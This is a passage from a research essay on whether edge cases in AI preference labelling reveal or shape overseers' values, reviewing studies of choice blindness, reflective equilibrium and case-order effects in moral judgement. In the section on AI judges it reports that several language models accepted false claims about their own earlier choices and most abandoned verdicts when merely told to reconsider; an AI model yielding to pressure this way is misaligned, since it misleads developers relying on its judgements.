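Someone who lists two favourable thoughts and then two unfavourable ones has median positions of 1.5 and 3.5, which gives a score of 1. The reverse order gives −1. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to start with the query they would normally have answered second, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared. This makes it less likely that people decided on a price and then listed thoughts to justify it, a possibility that the correlation alone left open.

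An overseer judging the router request might ask herself what the man could do with access, and what happens to him if the chatbot turns him away. After the hospital case, she will probably begin with the first question, and may then think of four reasons to refuse and one to help. If she began with the second question on another day, she might think of four reasons to help and one to refuse, even though her concerns were the same. This application is a conjecture, since query theorists have mostly studied prices, consumer decisions and choices between sooner and later rewards.

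Query theory is partly compatible with the view that edge cases reveal overseers' values. Like the context effects that Kivetz and colleagues discuss, it depends on something stable, since a person who cared nothing about privacy would not retrieve any reasons to do with privacy. A developer could ask half the overseers to consider the risks first and the other half to consider the man's needs first, then average the results. But that average gives the two orders equal weight, and nothing in the overseers' minds determines that the weights should be equal.

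### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

People's answers can also vary because they don't care about the question. Political scientists call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues try to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences in existing AI feedback. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user and a chatbot say hello, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which the researchers count as a non-attitude. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers count this as construction, because the answer could look balanced or evasive depending on which quality the person had in mind.

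The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Ghafouri and colleagues classify each response largely by its content, and they treat greetings as content on which nobody has a real preference. Their finding that inconsistent ratings of generic content are all non-attitudes therefore partly follows from the definition.

Ghafouri and colleagues' test of wording is better. A hundred people rated how harmful various requests were, and three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. In 70.8% of cases a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and another version of it 0. Carelessness might explain ratings like these, but they report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention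 checks, so it is an incomplete explanation. Three pairs are too few to show how common the effect is.

### Swapping people's choices

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson called this choice blindness.

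In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with AI feedback. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset that developers use to train reward models. After some choices, participants saw a new page with one answer, presented as the one they had selected as better, and were asked why they had chosen it. On four of the 20 trials, it was the answer they had rejected. The page did not label which of the two answers it was or show them side by side.

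Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never noticed any. When asked why people call Lucifer the morning star, one participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu takes the results as evidence that context shapes the preferences developers collect, but people may fail to report a swap for other reasons. To notice a swap, a person has to remember the text she chose, and someone can have a good reason to prefer one of two short, unfamiliar answers and soon forget the wording. She may also notice and say nothing, since objecting earns her no extra money. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that this was not her choice, so a participant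 who only complained about the quality of the answer counted as not having noticed. Some form of awareness appeared in 40% of participants, and nine described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards despite never having objected to a swap.

Some justifications also fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, although she was looking at the other one. Wu interprets this as implicit memory. It is at least some evidence against the idea that nothing lay behind the choice, because she still had her original reasons after the swap.

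Wu changed what people saw after they had chosen. Nobody does this in ordinary feedback work, where the first choice goes into the training data. So although people failed to notice 91% of the swaps, this does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, or even unstable. It shows that developers should put little trust in the written reasons people give for a label, since people can write equally fluent reasons for the opposite label.

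Evidence that a swap changes later choices would be more damaging to the revealing view, and Wu cites two such studies. In one, people later favoured the faces that experimenters had falsely told them they preferred. In the other, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a political survey, and those people's voting intentions shifted. People may still miss the swap because of poor memory, but politeness alone would not explain a new preference. Researchers could run the same test with AI feedback by showing overseers the pair again a week later, without any swap, to see whether they return to their first choice.

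### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as overseers, so Wu tried a version of the experiment on fifteen of them. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and gave its reasons. Wu then falsely told it that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. The models could catch the mistake by rereading their first reply, which was still in the conversation. A person who can no longer see their first answer has a harder task, so the human and model detection rates are not really comparable.

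In another condition, the first reply contained the choice but no reasons. Four of the fifteen models accepted the false report significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had the largest rise, from 1.5% to 51.7%. The paper's abstract describes a surge from near zero to over 50%, which is accurate for DeepSeek-R1 but not for the models as a group. Six models still noticed the false report almost every time.

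Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen but said that the other was much better and that it should reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for two others. Wu gave the models no argument to learn from, whereas a person who changes her mind when someone disagrees may have learned something. The person who words the follow-up question to a judge like this can largely determine its final verdict.

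Models were also more likely to accept a false report when their original preference was weak, and Wu notes that wrong labels harm a reward model most on close pairs. But "weak" here meant that the model's choice disagreed with the label in the human dataset, which is a poor measure of how strongly the model preferred its choice. All fifteen models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for the models developers now use as judges.

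## The view that edge cases help people work out what they value

Suppose an overseer rejects the request from the man with the router because the chatbot cannot check that the router is his. She later approves an answer that explains to a woman how to reset the forgotten password to her laptop. She then notices that the chatbot cannot check who owns the laptop either. She looks for a difference between the two requests and finds none that matters to her. She decides that refusing everyone who has forgotten a password would do more harm than helping an occasional thief, so she changes her decision about the router.

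She did not hold that verdict before the session, since her first answer was the opposite. On the reflection view, the verdict is still her own. She already cared about privacy and about people locked out of their own things. The laptop case showed her that her verdicts conflicted, and she resolved the conflict for a reason she can state. Supporters of this view can agree with Fischhoff that people often derive particular answers from basic values, but they add that some derivations are better than others and that comparing cases helps people find the better ones.

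This affects how a developer should use her two verdicts on the router, which a standard reward model would average. If she constructed both, the developer has no reason to prefer either. But if she reached the second by correcting the first, the developer should train only on the second.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have described a procedure for this kind of correction. In 1955 Nelson Goodman argued that people justify the rules they use to generalise from past cases by checking rules and particular inferences against each other. They amend a rule if it would allow an inference they won't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the end point reflective equilibrium.

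In Rawls's version, a person starts with her considered judgements, which are moral verdicts she reached in good conditions and holds with confidence. She then looks for principles that account for them. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she is less willing to keep, and repeats this until her principles and judgements fit together. In "wide" reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed in 1979, she also weighs rival principles and the background theories that support them.

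The overseer might start with the principle that a chatbot should never help anyone get into a device unless it can check who owns the device. That fits her first verdict on the router but not her verdict on the laptop. She could give up the laptop verdict or loosen the principle so that the chatbot helps unless something suggests theft. If she loosens it, she then tries the new principle on a man who says he found a phone on a train and wants to unlock it to trace the owner. If the new principle implies that the chatbot should help him and she is unwilling to let it, she has to revise the principle or her verdict again.

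Edge cases supply the conflicts that this procedure needs. But Rawls told people to set aside judgements they make hesitantly, or while upset or frightened. The overseer will hesitate over some of the close calls that active learning picks, and a shocking case may upset her. Rawls would have her use her confident verdicts to settle the doubtful ones, whereas a reward model learns from both in the same way.

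### Consistency reasoning

Since 2012 the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have defended an account called consistency reasoning, in which people compare particular cases without having to state a moral principle. It begins when someone has judged two cases differently although they are, "by one's own lights, similar in morally relevant respects", a phrase that Rehren and Blunden (2024) quote in *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves*. If she can find no relevant difference, she can either keep both verdicts and give up any claim to have a good reason for either, or revise the one that is harder to defend. Campbell and Kumar think people dislike moral inconsistency enough to revise their verdicts fairly often.

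The overseer reasoned this way about the router and the laptop before she had any principle in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents the account as an optimistic response to the finding that people's verdicts on a case vary with arbitrary details of how researchers present it. According to this response, people's quick emotional reactions often clash with their slower thinking, and comparing cases is a sensible way to deal with the clash.

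### When a case weakens a principle

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), by Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel, describes the two experiments closest to reflective equilibrium. Participants considered a dilemma in which someone could produce the best overall result only by doing something that an overwhelming majority judged inappropriate. (In a standard philosophical example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs.) The dilemma was an edge case in that it set two principles against each other. The majority's verdict contradicted a utilitarian principle that participants otherwise strongly endorsed, and after considering the dilemma they revised their belief in the principle. The revision lasted several hours.

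This is what we would expect if people followed Rawls's procedure and were surer of the verdict than of the principle. It is also some evidence against the idea that the dilemma only briefly brought a prohibition to mind, because that effect should fade. But several hours is not long, and participants may have remembered their first rating and repeated it. The result also doesn't show whether an opposite case, in which following the prohibition leads to a catastrophe, would have restored their confidence in the principle just as easily.

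Changes of view can last longer when people spend months on the arguments. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, compared 137 Princeton students on an introductory moral philosophy course with 62 students who did not take it. At the start and end of the semester, the students rated the morality of eating meat, restricting immigration and other controversial practices on a seven-point scale, and rated how far each judgement rested on intuition and on deliberation. The philosophy students' views changed by a quarter of a point more on average than the other students' views. Their views did not change on seatbelt laws or vaccine mandates, two topics the course had no time to cover, so they were probably responding to particular arguments rather than just becoming readier to change their minds.

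However, the students who changed their views were mainly those who had come to rely less on intuition. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence but did not predict a change of view. These are correlations among students' reports of their own thinking, and the students had chosen their courses, but they make it less clear that people reason their way from arguments to new conclusions. The arguments may instead have made students doubt their first reactions, which can still be a good reason to revise a verdict. The overseer might come to distrust her unease about the router once she notices that the laptop did not trouble her. But a developer should not treat her growing confidence as a sign that she has worked anything out.

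### Criteria that change during labelling

Researchers who study labelling had noticed similar changes before anyone trained chatbots on human feedback. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014), Todd Kulesza and colleagues used the term "concept evolution" for the way people refine their idea of a category as they label more examples. Their tool let people sort items into groups and postpone decisions on the doubtful ones, so they could change their minds about a group without relabelling every item by hand.

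Shreya Shankar and colleagues found a similar effect, which they called criteria drift, among people who check the output of language models (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them decide on the criteria. If so, a developer cannot settle the criteria in advance and then ask overseers to apply them. An overseer's early and late labels may follow different criteria even if she is careful throughout.

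Criteria can drift without improving. Someone who grades fifty long-winded answers may come to accept long-windedness because she is used to it. A change in her criteria counts as working something out only if she would make it again after seeing the same examples in a different order, and neither concept evolution nor criteria drift guarantees that.

### Questions from a language model

Some researchers have built systems meant to help people reflect. One, described in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to interview people about what they want. Each of the study's 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. The interviewer, GPT-4, invented edge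 cases for some participants. The researchers gave it the example of a starving person who steals bread that would otherwise go to waste. It asked other participants yes-or-no or open-ended questions. For comparison, some people wrote down their preferences without being interviewed, and in the articles task others labelled real examples.

Participants then judged a set of test cases (28 in the bread task). GPT-4 used what each person had said earlier to predict the probability that they would answer "yes" to each case. A prediction of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much and how quickly each method improved this score.

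Open-ended questions did better than every comparison method in the article and email tasks. In the email task, only the invented edge cases were significantly better than asking nothing. In the bread task, which most resembles an overseer's work, open-ended questions only matched what people wrote unaided. After the full five minutes, many of the advantages were no longer statistically significant, so much of the benefit was in getting results sooner.

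For the reflection view, participants' opinions of the process are more interesting than the scores. When participants rated how far the language model's questions had raised issues they had not considered, the average ratings were higher in the bread and email address tasks than in the article task. Li and colleagues attribute this to trickier edge cases. Participants who had written down their own views also overestimated how complete what they had written was. In the bread task, they rated their coverage of the important issues at 5.4 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 4.8 afterwards. In the article task, the rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9.

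A defender of the revealing view could agree with all of this. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, and then accepted one that ended in .edu. She may never have considered .edu, in which case the example helped her complete her idea of an email address, or she may have always accepted such addresses and forgotten to mention them. It would be stronger evidence of reflection if people changed a verdict after thinking about a new consideration.

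Li and colleagues looked for changed verdicts, though their worry was that the interviewer might be influencing people. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people questioned by a language model with the share among people who had written their views alone. They found no shift. That is reassuring, but the comparison is fairly weak. The bread task compared 91 people with 30, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of up to ten percentage points on any one scenario. Equal shares could also hide people who moved in opposite directions. If the interviews had helped people work out their values, some verdicts ought to have changed, so the result also counts a little against the reflection view, unless five minutes of writing prompted the same reflection in the comparison group.

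The researchers also replaced participants with language models instructed to follow a particular outlook, such as Kant's ethics. The results resembled those from people for articles and email addresses but not for bread. Li and colleagues suggest that one line of instructions cannot capture the subtlety of human moral reasoning. Someone who already has a complete moral theory also has much less to work out, which is another reason not to test such methods on simulated overseers.

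### Reflective dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, went further by trying to help people form their preferences before a model learned them. In their first study, 21 participants defined "respectful" behaviour for a blue agent that picked apples on a small grid, where each of four agents owned an orchard. Each participant commented on a few varied examples of the agent's behaviour. A language model (GPT-3.5) then guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others they might consider. The participant replied, and could go through the examples again if their idea of respect had changed. The system then picked the example it was most uncertain about, and the participant gave a verdict on it and explained why. The same language model then served as the reward model, using the whole conversation.

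Participants then labelled 50 new scenarios, 20 of which the researchers used as a test. The reward model predicted those labels with a balanced accuracy of 68%, where guessing would give 50%. A version that picked examples the same way but left out the dialogue reached 59%. In the second study, nine participants made choices for a self-driving car that could not avoid harming someone, and the accuracies were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. With so few people, the size of the second difference is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 27 percentage points.

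Seven of the 21 participants in the first study said during the dialogue that their definition had changed, but only one of the nine in the second did. In interviews, several of the first group described starting with a simple idea, such as staying in one's own orchard, and widening it when an example did not fit. Some also said the system's suggestions led them to reconsider. One participant in the car study "realized the need to consider new factors when initial factors were equal", while another reported using the same rules throughout.

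The higher accuracy does not establish that the dialogue brought people closer to their own values, because participants labelled the test scenarios only after the conversation. If the system suggested that a respectful agent clears rubbish before it picks apples, and a participant who had never thought about rubbish adopted the idea, her labels would then depend partly on rubbish. The model given the conversation could use that information to predict her labels, which the version without dialogue would lack. Accuracy would rise whether she had discovered something she cared about or had picked up a suggestion. Blair and colleagues point out that their system also did better for people with fixed opinions, which suggests that the dialogue helped people explain themselves. A developer could learn more by asking half the participants to label the scenarios both before and after the conversation.

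The dialogue also was not always the best way to predict a person's labels. In the car study, small neural networks, each trained on 30 labels from one participant, averaged 79%, compared with 65% for the dialogue, which used six examples. For the apple-picking agent, networks trained the same way reached only 59%. Conversation seems to help most when examples are scarce and people mean different things by the same word.

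### Do people really reason this way?

Campbell and Kumar write that there is plenty of evidence that consistency reasoning changes people's moral opinions. Rehren and Blunden went through their publications and found three papers cited for the claim, all experiments in which verdicts on trolley dilemmas depended on the order of the cases. None mentions consistency reasoning. Campbell and Kumar infer it from the order effects, because someone who saw no relevant difference between two cases would carry the first verdict over to the second. But the order could instead matter because people revise a general belief more after one case than after another, or because the first case draws their attention to a causal structure that they then see in the second. Rehren and Blunden add that the shifts are small, around half a point on a seven-point scale, and that they know of no research on whether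 changes due to moral reasoning typically last.

Some of these criticisms matter less for overseers. Rehren and Blunden ask whether reasoning explains changes as large as the rejection of slavery, and a half-point shift is little evidence that it does. But a shift of that size can be enough to change an overseer's verdict when the case is a close call. One of the rival explanations also fits the reflection view fairly well. If people revise a general belief in response to a case, they are doing roughly what Goodman and Rawls described, even if Campbell and Kumar are wrong about the mechanism.

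The evidence on reflection in general is harder to answer. Rehren and Blunden cite a review of experiments that encouraged people to reflect on moral questions or made it harder for them to do so. Most of the experiments found no significant effect on people's judgements. A defender can reply that people with different values should move in different directions when they reflect, so the average may hardly change. The reply is fair, but it makes the view difficult to refute unless its defenders say what pattern they expect.

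### Where the reasoning starts

Even if people reason their way to consistency, the result may depend on the case they start from. Suppose an overseer judges ten requests for help getting into a wifi network. The first comes from a man who sends a photograph of his own router and its label, and the last from a man who says the network is his neighbour's. Each request is so similar to the next that she sees no difference worth acting on. If she treats like cases alike, she may keep approving requests well past the middle when she starts from the innocent end, and keep refusing them well past the middle when she starts from the other. The requests in the middle would then get opposite verdicts depending on where she started, even though she reasoned at every step in the way Campbell and Kumar recommend.

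The same can happen with two cases. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, her confidence is 0.6 in refusing the router request and 0.6 in granting the laptop request, and that committing to a verdict adds 0.1 to her confidence in it. When she notices the inconsistency, she keeps her first verdict and revises the other, so the order decides whether she refuses both people or helps both. If her confidence in granting the laptop request were 0.8, she would help both people in either order. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the starting case matters most where initial convictions are about equally strong, and active learning often selects such cases.

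When a language model asks the questions, a person's first answer can also determine the later questions. Li and colleagues ran part of their study with an open model called Mixtral, which tended to keep asking about the first interest a person mentioned. One participant said she loved post-apocalyptic fiction, and more than ten turns later she asked to talk about running instead. The model then asked how running might build resilience in an emergency. An overseer questioned this way could form consistent views on a very narrow range of considerations.

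Defenders of reflective equilibrium can say that she has stopped too early. She should also go through the requests in reverse order, notice that she judges the middle ones differently, and look for a reason to draw the line somewhere. Perhaps she decides that it should depend on whether the person seems to have the device in front of them. If she finds no such reason, her values may not settle the middle cases. Rawls declined to ask whether different people's considered judgements would lead to the same principles, but a developer has to ask at least whether one person's would, whatever order they took the cases in.

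### Telling working out from manufacture

The most direct test is to give randomly chosen groups different sequences of edge cases, let them compare and revise, and see whether their verdicts converge. If overseers are working out values they already hold, the verdicts should converge once each group has had time to meet the considerations that the others met first. Tufano's groups of vinegar drinkers instead drifted apart with practice. Researchers should also compare how widely verdicts vary within each group, because two groups can have the same average even when individuals within each have moved in opposite directions.

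On the reflection view, the reason an overseer gives for changing her verdict should both explain the change and predict her later verdicts. A good explanation is not enough, because Wu's participants wrote fluent justifications for answers they had rejected. Suppose she changed her mind about the router because ownership of the laptop was just as hard to check. Proof that the router belongs to a neighbour should then change her verdict again, but a more polite request should not. A developer could test this by varying one detail at a time to see which ones change her verdict. If her verdicts depend on details she never mentioned, such as how alarming the previous case was, her stated reason probably had little to do with the change.

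She should also still endorse the verdict later. A developer could show her the router request again after a few weeks and ask her to judge it afresh. Her endorsement alone would be weak evidence, because experiments with swapped photographs suggest that people can become attached to choices they never made. It would be more informative if the developer then told her which cases she saw first, showed her the best reasons of people who started with other cases and reached the opposite verdict, and asked whether she wanted to keep her own. If she learns that she saw the hospital attack just before the router request and decides that it made her too suspicious, there is more reason to call her revised verdict hers than her original one.

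## Does the order of the cases change the verdicts, and is the change learning?

An order effect occurs when the verdict on a case depends on which cases came before it. For example, overseers might refuse the router request more often just after judging the hospital attack. This need not be an error or a sign that they had no values to report, because thinking about one case may have taught them something relevant to the next.

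Psychologists have mostly studied order effects with two versions of the trolley problem, both of which set saving lives against not killing. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and Vicki can flip a switch that diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, Jane can save the five only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing the hiker.

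### Philosophers and the trolley

The order of the cases influenced even professional philosophers, many of whom teach them. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers, asking each person to rate one case and then the other. According to Schwitzgebel's later summary, 73% of the philosophers who saw a Push-type case first gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of those who saw a Switch-type case first.

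Later in the questionnaire, the philosophers said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means of helping others than to cause the same harm as a side effect. Jane uses the hiker to stop the boxcar, but Vicki does not use the person on the sidetrack, because the five would be just as safe if the sidetrack were empty. Someone who accepts the doctrine has a reason to judge Push worse than Switch, and someone who has just rated them the same has a reason to reject it. Only 46% of the philosophers who had seen Push first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who had seen Switch first. Some of them had apparently picked a principle to fit their verdicts. If a developer had asked these philosophers to vote on a written rule at the end of the session, which case they saw first could have decided the result.

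More training did not reduce the effect of order. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that among philosophers with a PhD in ethics, 75% rated the cases the same when Push came first, and 50% did when Switch came first. These are differences between groups, so they do not show that every philosopher is easily influenced. A gap of 19 percentage points could arise if the order affected only one philosopher in five.

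In a larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested several things that might have protected people from the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and added a case called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Push went from 5.5 to 5.2 and Drop from 4.8 to 4.3. The shifts average about half a point, which Rehren and Blunden consider small, but Switch moved a full point, from slightly good to slightly bad.

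Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others. They were also less likely to rate the two cases the same (39% did, against 54%). The instruction therefore changed how they judged, but it did not reduce the order effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, who claimed expertise on it, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. It looked larger among professors specialising in ethics, though that may be chance.

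A supporter of the reflection view could fairly object that a 15-second delay is nothing like reflective equilibrium, since participants could not go back to the first case and nobody pointed out that their two ratings might conflict. But the delay is probably a realistic model of paid labelling work, and asking overseers to think carefully is one of the first things a developer would try.

### Stable and labile cases

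The order of the cases changed verdicts on Switch much more than verdicts on Push. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, had already found this pattern in other researchers' results. Psychologists call Switch labile because people judged it more harshly after Push, and Push stable because people judged it about the same whether or not they had seen Switch first.

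Wiegmann and colleagues then tested a sequence of five cases, each only slightly different from the next. In all of them, a train is about to kill three railway workers, and the only way to save them kills one stranger. They placed three cases between Push and Switch: a trapdoor case, one in which a second train carrying a passenger blocks the first, and one in which an empty train blocks it but runs someone over on the way. Fifty people rated whether the action should be taken, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely). Half started with Switch and half with Push. A separate group of 100 students had each judged a single case.

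| Case | Judged alone | Sequence starting with Switch | Sequence starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trapdoor | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Train with a passenger | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Empty train | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

About 70% of participants approved of flipping the switch when they judged it first, and about 70% disapproved when they judged it last. Of the 20 people who judged Push first and rejected it, only three later approved of an action. Of the 17 who judged Switch first and approved of it, 11 had changed to disapproving by the time they reached Push.

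An overseer who tries to treat like cases alike might, as argued earlier, carry her first verdict past the middle of a series of wifi requests, whichever end she starts from. In this experiment, people carried their first verdict over only when they started from the forbidden end. Those who started with Switch gave about the same ratings as people who saw only one case.

The experiment was small, so the identical averages for Push don't rule out an order effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had about 700 ratings of Push, and they found that people judged it slightly less harshly when it came after Switch. The safer conclusion is that order affects some cases much more than others.

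### What has to carry over

In *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, Wiegmann and Okan (2012) found that judging Push first lowered ratings of Switch from 4.02 to 3.28, but reading an upsetting story first did not affect them. One story was about incest between a brother and sister, and the other was a news report about parents who neglected their baby while they raised a virtual child in an online game. This suggests that Push does not lower the ratings just by upsetting people.

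An earlier case apparently has to resemble the later one to affect its verdict. People strongly disapproved of a version of Push in which the man's death saves nobody, but it had no significant effect on ratings of Switch. Those ratings did fall after a case in which a doctor kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save three patients, though less than after Push. The doctor case has a different story from Switch but the same trade-off between lives. By analogy, the hospital attack would influence an overseer's verdict on the router because both involve getting into a system without clear permission, not because the attack is horrible. An equally horrible request about poison might have no effect on that verdict.

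Wiegmann and Okan also asked some people to read Push without judging it. Reading it lowered their ratings of Switch as much as judging it did. This counts against the idea that people want to stay consistent with an answer they have already given, because these people had given no public answer, even if they had judged Push silently.

The researchers also tried to produce the opposite effect, in which a case that most people approve of makes later ones seem more acceptable. They made people justify their verdict on Switch, in case having a stated principle mattered. They also preceded Switch with a case in which someone can save either three people or one, to bring to mind the principle of saving the greater number. Neither changed the later ratings. "Do not kill" may carry over from case to case more easily than "save more people" does, but the experiments do not establish why.

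### Judges, jurors and shipwrecked sailors

Trolley cases are artificial, and people may treat them as puzzles. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, ran five studies of more realistic cases, with 1,023 participants in total. Three of the studies tested the effect of order. The first case had no authority over the second, unlike a binding precedent in court.

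In the first study, 199 people acted as judges. A hospital patient wants to kill himself on the premises so that his organs can save two others, and he and the hospital ask the court whether this is lawful. He has multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. Participants rated how acceptable the request was on a scale from 0 to 100. The multiple sclerosis case averaged 57.9 when it came first and 43.4 when it followed the depression case. The share of participants who granted that request fell from 62% to 39%, so the order reversed the majority's ruling. The average for the depression case changed less, from 32.8 when it came first to 27.2 when it came second, and that difference could be chance.

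The second study used a shipwreck, loosely based on an English murder trial of 1884. In one version, the captain and the mate secretly decide to kill and eat the sleeping apprentice. In the other, all three sailors draw lots, the captain loses, and the other two kill and eat him. Participants acted as jurors and rated how reasonable it was for the killers to plead that circumstances had forced them. The average rating for the apprentice's case was 51.5 when it came first and 36.2 when it came after the captain's. The rating for the captain's case was stable, at 69.3 when it came first and 64.4 when it came second.

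People judged the apprentice's killers more harshly after a case they had judged more leniently. Earlier research on pairs of moral dilemmas had not found verdicts moving away from the previous one. The result also doesn't fit the pattern Wiegmann and colleagues had described, in which only disapproval carries over to the next case. A third study found the same effect, with 71% of participants finding the apprentice's killers guilty when they saw only that case and 92% when they had already judged the captain case.

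### Consistency and salience

Troop and Lagnado compare two kinds of theory. According to consistency theories, people want their second answer to fit their first, perhaps because they would otherwise look careless or biased. The verdict on each case in a pair should then shift towards the verdict on the other when that case comes second. According to salience theories, the first case draws attention to something that people would otherwise overlook in the second. The verdict on only one case in the pair need then shift, and it can shift in either direction.

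The multiple sclerosis result fits a consistency theory if people also find it hard to approve of the depression request under any circumstances, which would explain why verdicts on that request did not change. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's three trolley cases, verdicts all moved towards the verdict on the case before, as consistency theories predict. The apprentice case does not fit these theories, because people who wanted to look consistent would have become more lenient after the captain case.

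Salience theories can explain the apprentice case. Someone who has just read about sailors drawing lots knows that the captain and mate ignored a fairer way to choose. If this explains the verdicts, telling people that the sailors could have drawn lots should have the same effect. In the third study, a prosecutor told some participants this, but the verdicts barely changed. In the fourth, students discussed the apprentice case in groups of up to six, which might have led them to think of a lottery themselves. About 72% voted guilty, the same as among students who worked alone. In the fifth, the prosecutor told the story of the whaling ship *Essex*, whose starving survivors drew lots. The share of guilty verdicts was 68%, against 63% without the story, a difference that could be chance.

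Troop and Lagnado conclude that their evidence gives salience theories little support. The fifth study is weaker evidence than it looks, however. When the researchers asked what the sailors could have done differently, only 37% of those who had heard about the *Essex* mentioned a fairer way of choosing, compared with 9% of the others. Judging the captain case presumably made everyone aware of the lottery, and it raised guilty verdicts by 21 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to the number of people who become aware, the *Essex* story should have raised guilty verdicts by six or seven points. It raised them by five, so the result is close to what a salience theory predicts, in a study too small to detect it. (The ratings of how reasonable the killers had been hardly moved, which fits the researchers' reading better.)

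The captain case may also have given people a standard of comparison, as judging two killings together may have done in Landy and colleagues' experiments. A prosecutor's remark would not do this, because it doesn't give jurors a second killing to compare with the first.

Another possible explanation is that people simply become stricter after their first case. In the first two studies, each of the four cases got a lower average rating when people judged it second, although two of the four differences could be due to chance. Troop and Lagnado could not rule this explanation out, because nobody in those studies judged an unrelated case first. But the upsetting stories did not make people stricter about Switch, and people judged Push and Drop slightly more favorably when they came second, so greater strictness cannot explain order effects in general.

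### Updating effects and ordering effects

Many philosophers take order effects as evidence that verdicts on unusual cases are unreliable. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, think the argument depends on an ambiguity. Its steps are roughly these:

1. People's verdicts on a case depend on the order in which they see the cases.
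2. Nobody should rely on judgements that depend on order in this way.
3. So nobody should rely on people's verdicts on such cases.

The first premise can mean two things. Researchers usually ask for a verdict after each case, so someone who judges Switch first has seen only Switch, while someone who judges it second has also seen Push and may have learned something from it. Horne and Livengood call the resulting difference in verdicts an updating effect. They reserve "genuine ordering effect" for a difference that appears when people have seen all the cases before they answer, so that only the order can explain it.

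A perfectly rational person can show an updating effect. Suppose an overseer starts with even odds on whether it is wrong to kill one person to save several. Thinking about Push multiplies the odds that it is wrong by three, and thinking about Switch halves them. If she sees Switch first, she judges it at odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33. If she sees Push first, her odds go up to 3 to 1 and then down to 3 to 2, so she judges Switch at 0.60. Her verdict on Switch depends on the order, but once she has seen both cases she is at 0.60 either way, so a researcher who waited until then to ask would find no order effect.

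If the argument is about updating effects, its first premise is well supported but its second is false, because it is sensible to learn from one case before judging another. If it is about genuine ordering effects, the second premise looks more plausible but the evidence for the first is weak. Horne and Livengood add that the second premise, applied strictly, would also require us to distrust perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning, because order affects those too. Sometimes the order is itself evidence, since a smile that turns into a frown means something different from a frown that turns into a smile.

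Their distinction removes one reason to distrust a verdict, but they accept that a judgement with an updating effect may still be unreliable. The experiment in which a single dilemma weakened people's belief in a principle for several hours also showed an updating effect, which could be learning or just influence.

### Schwitzgebel's reply

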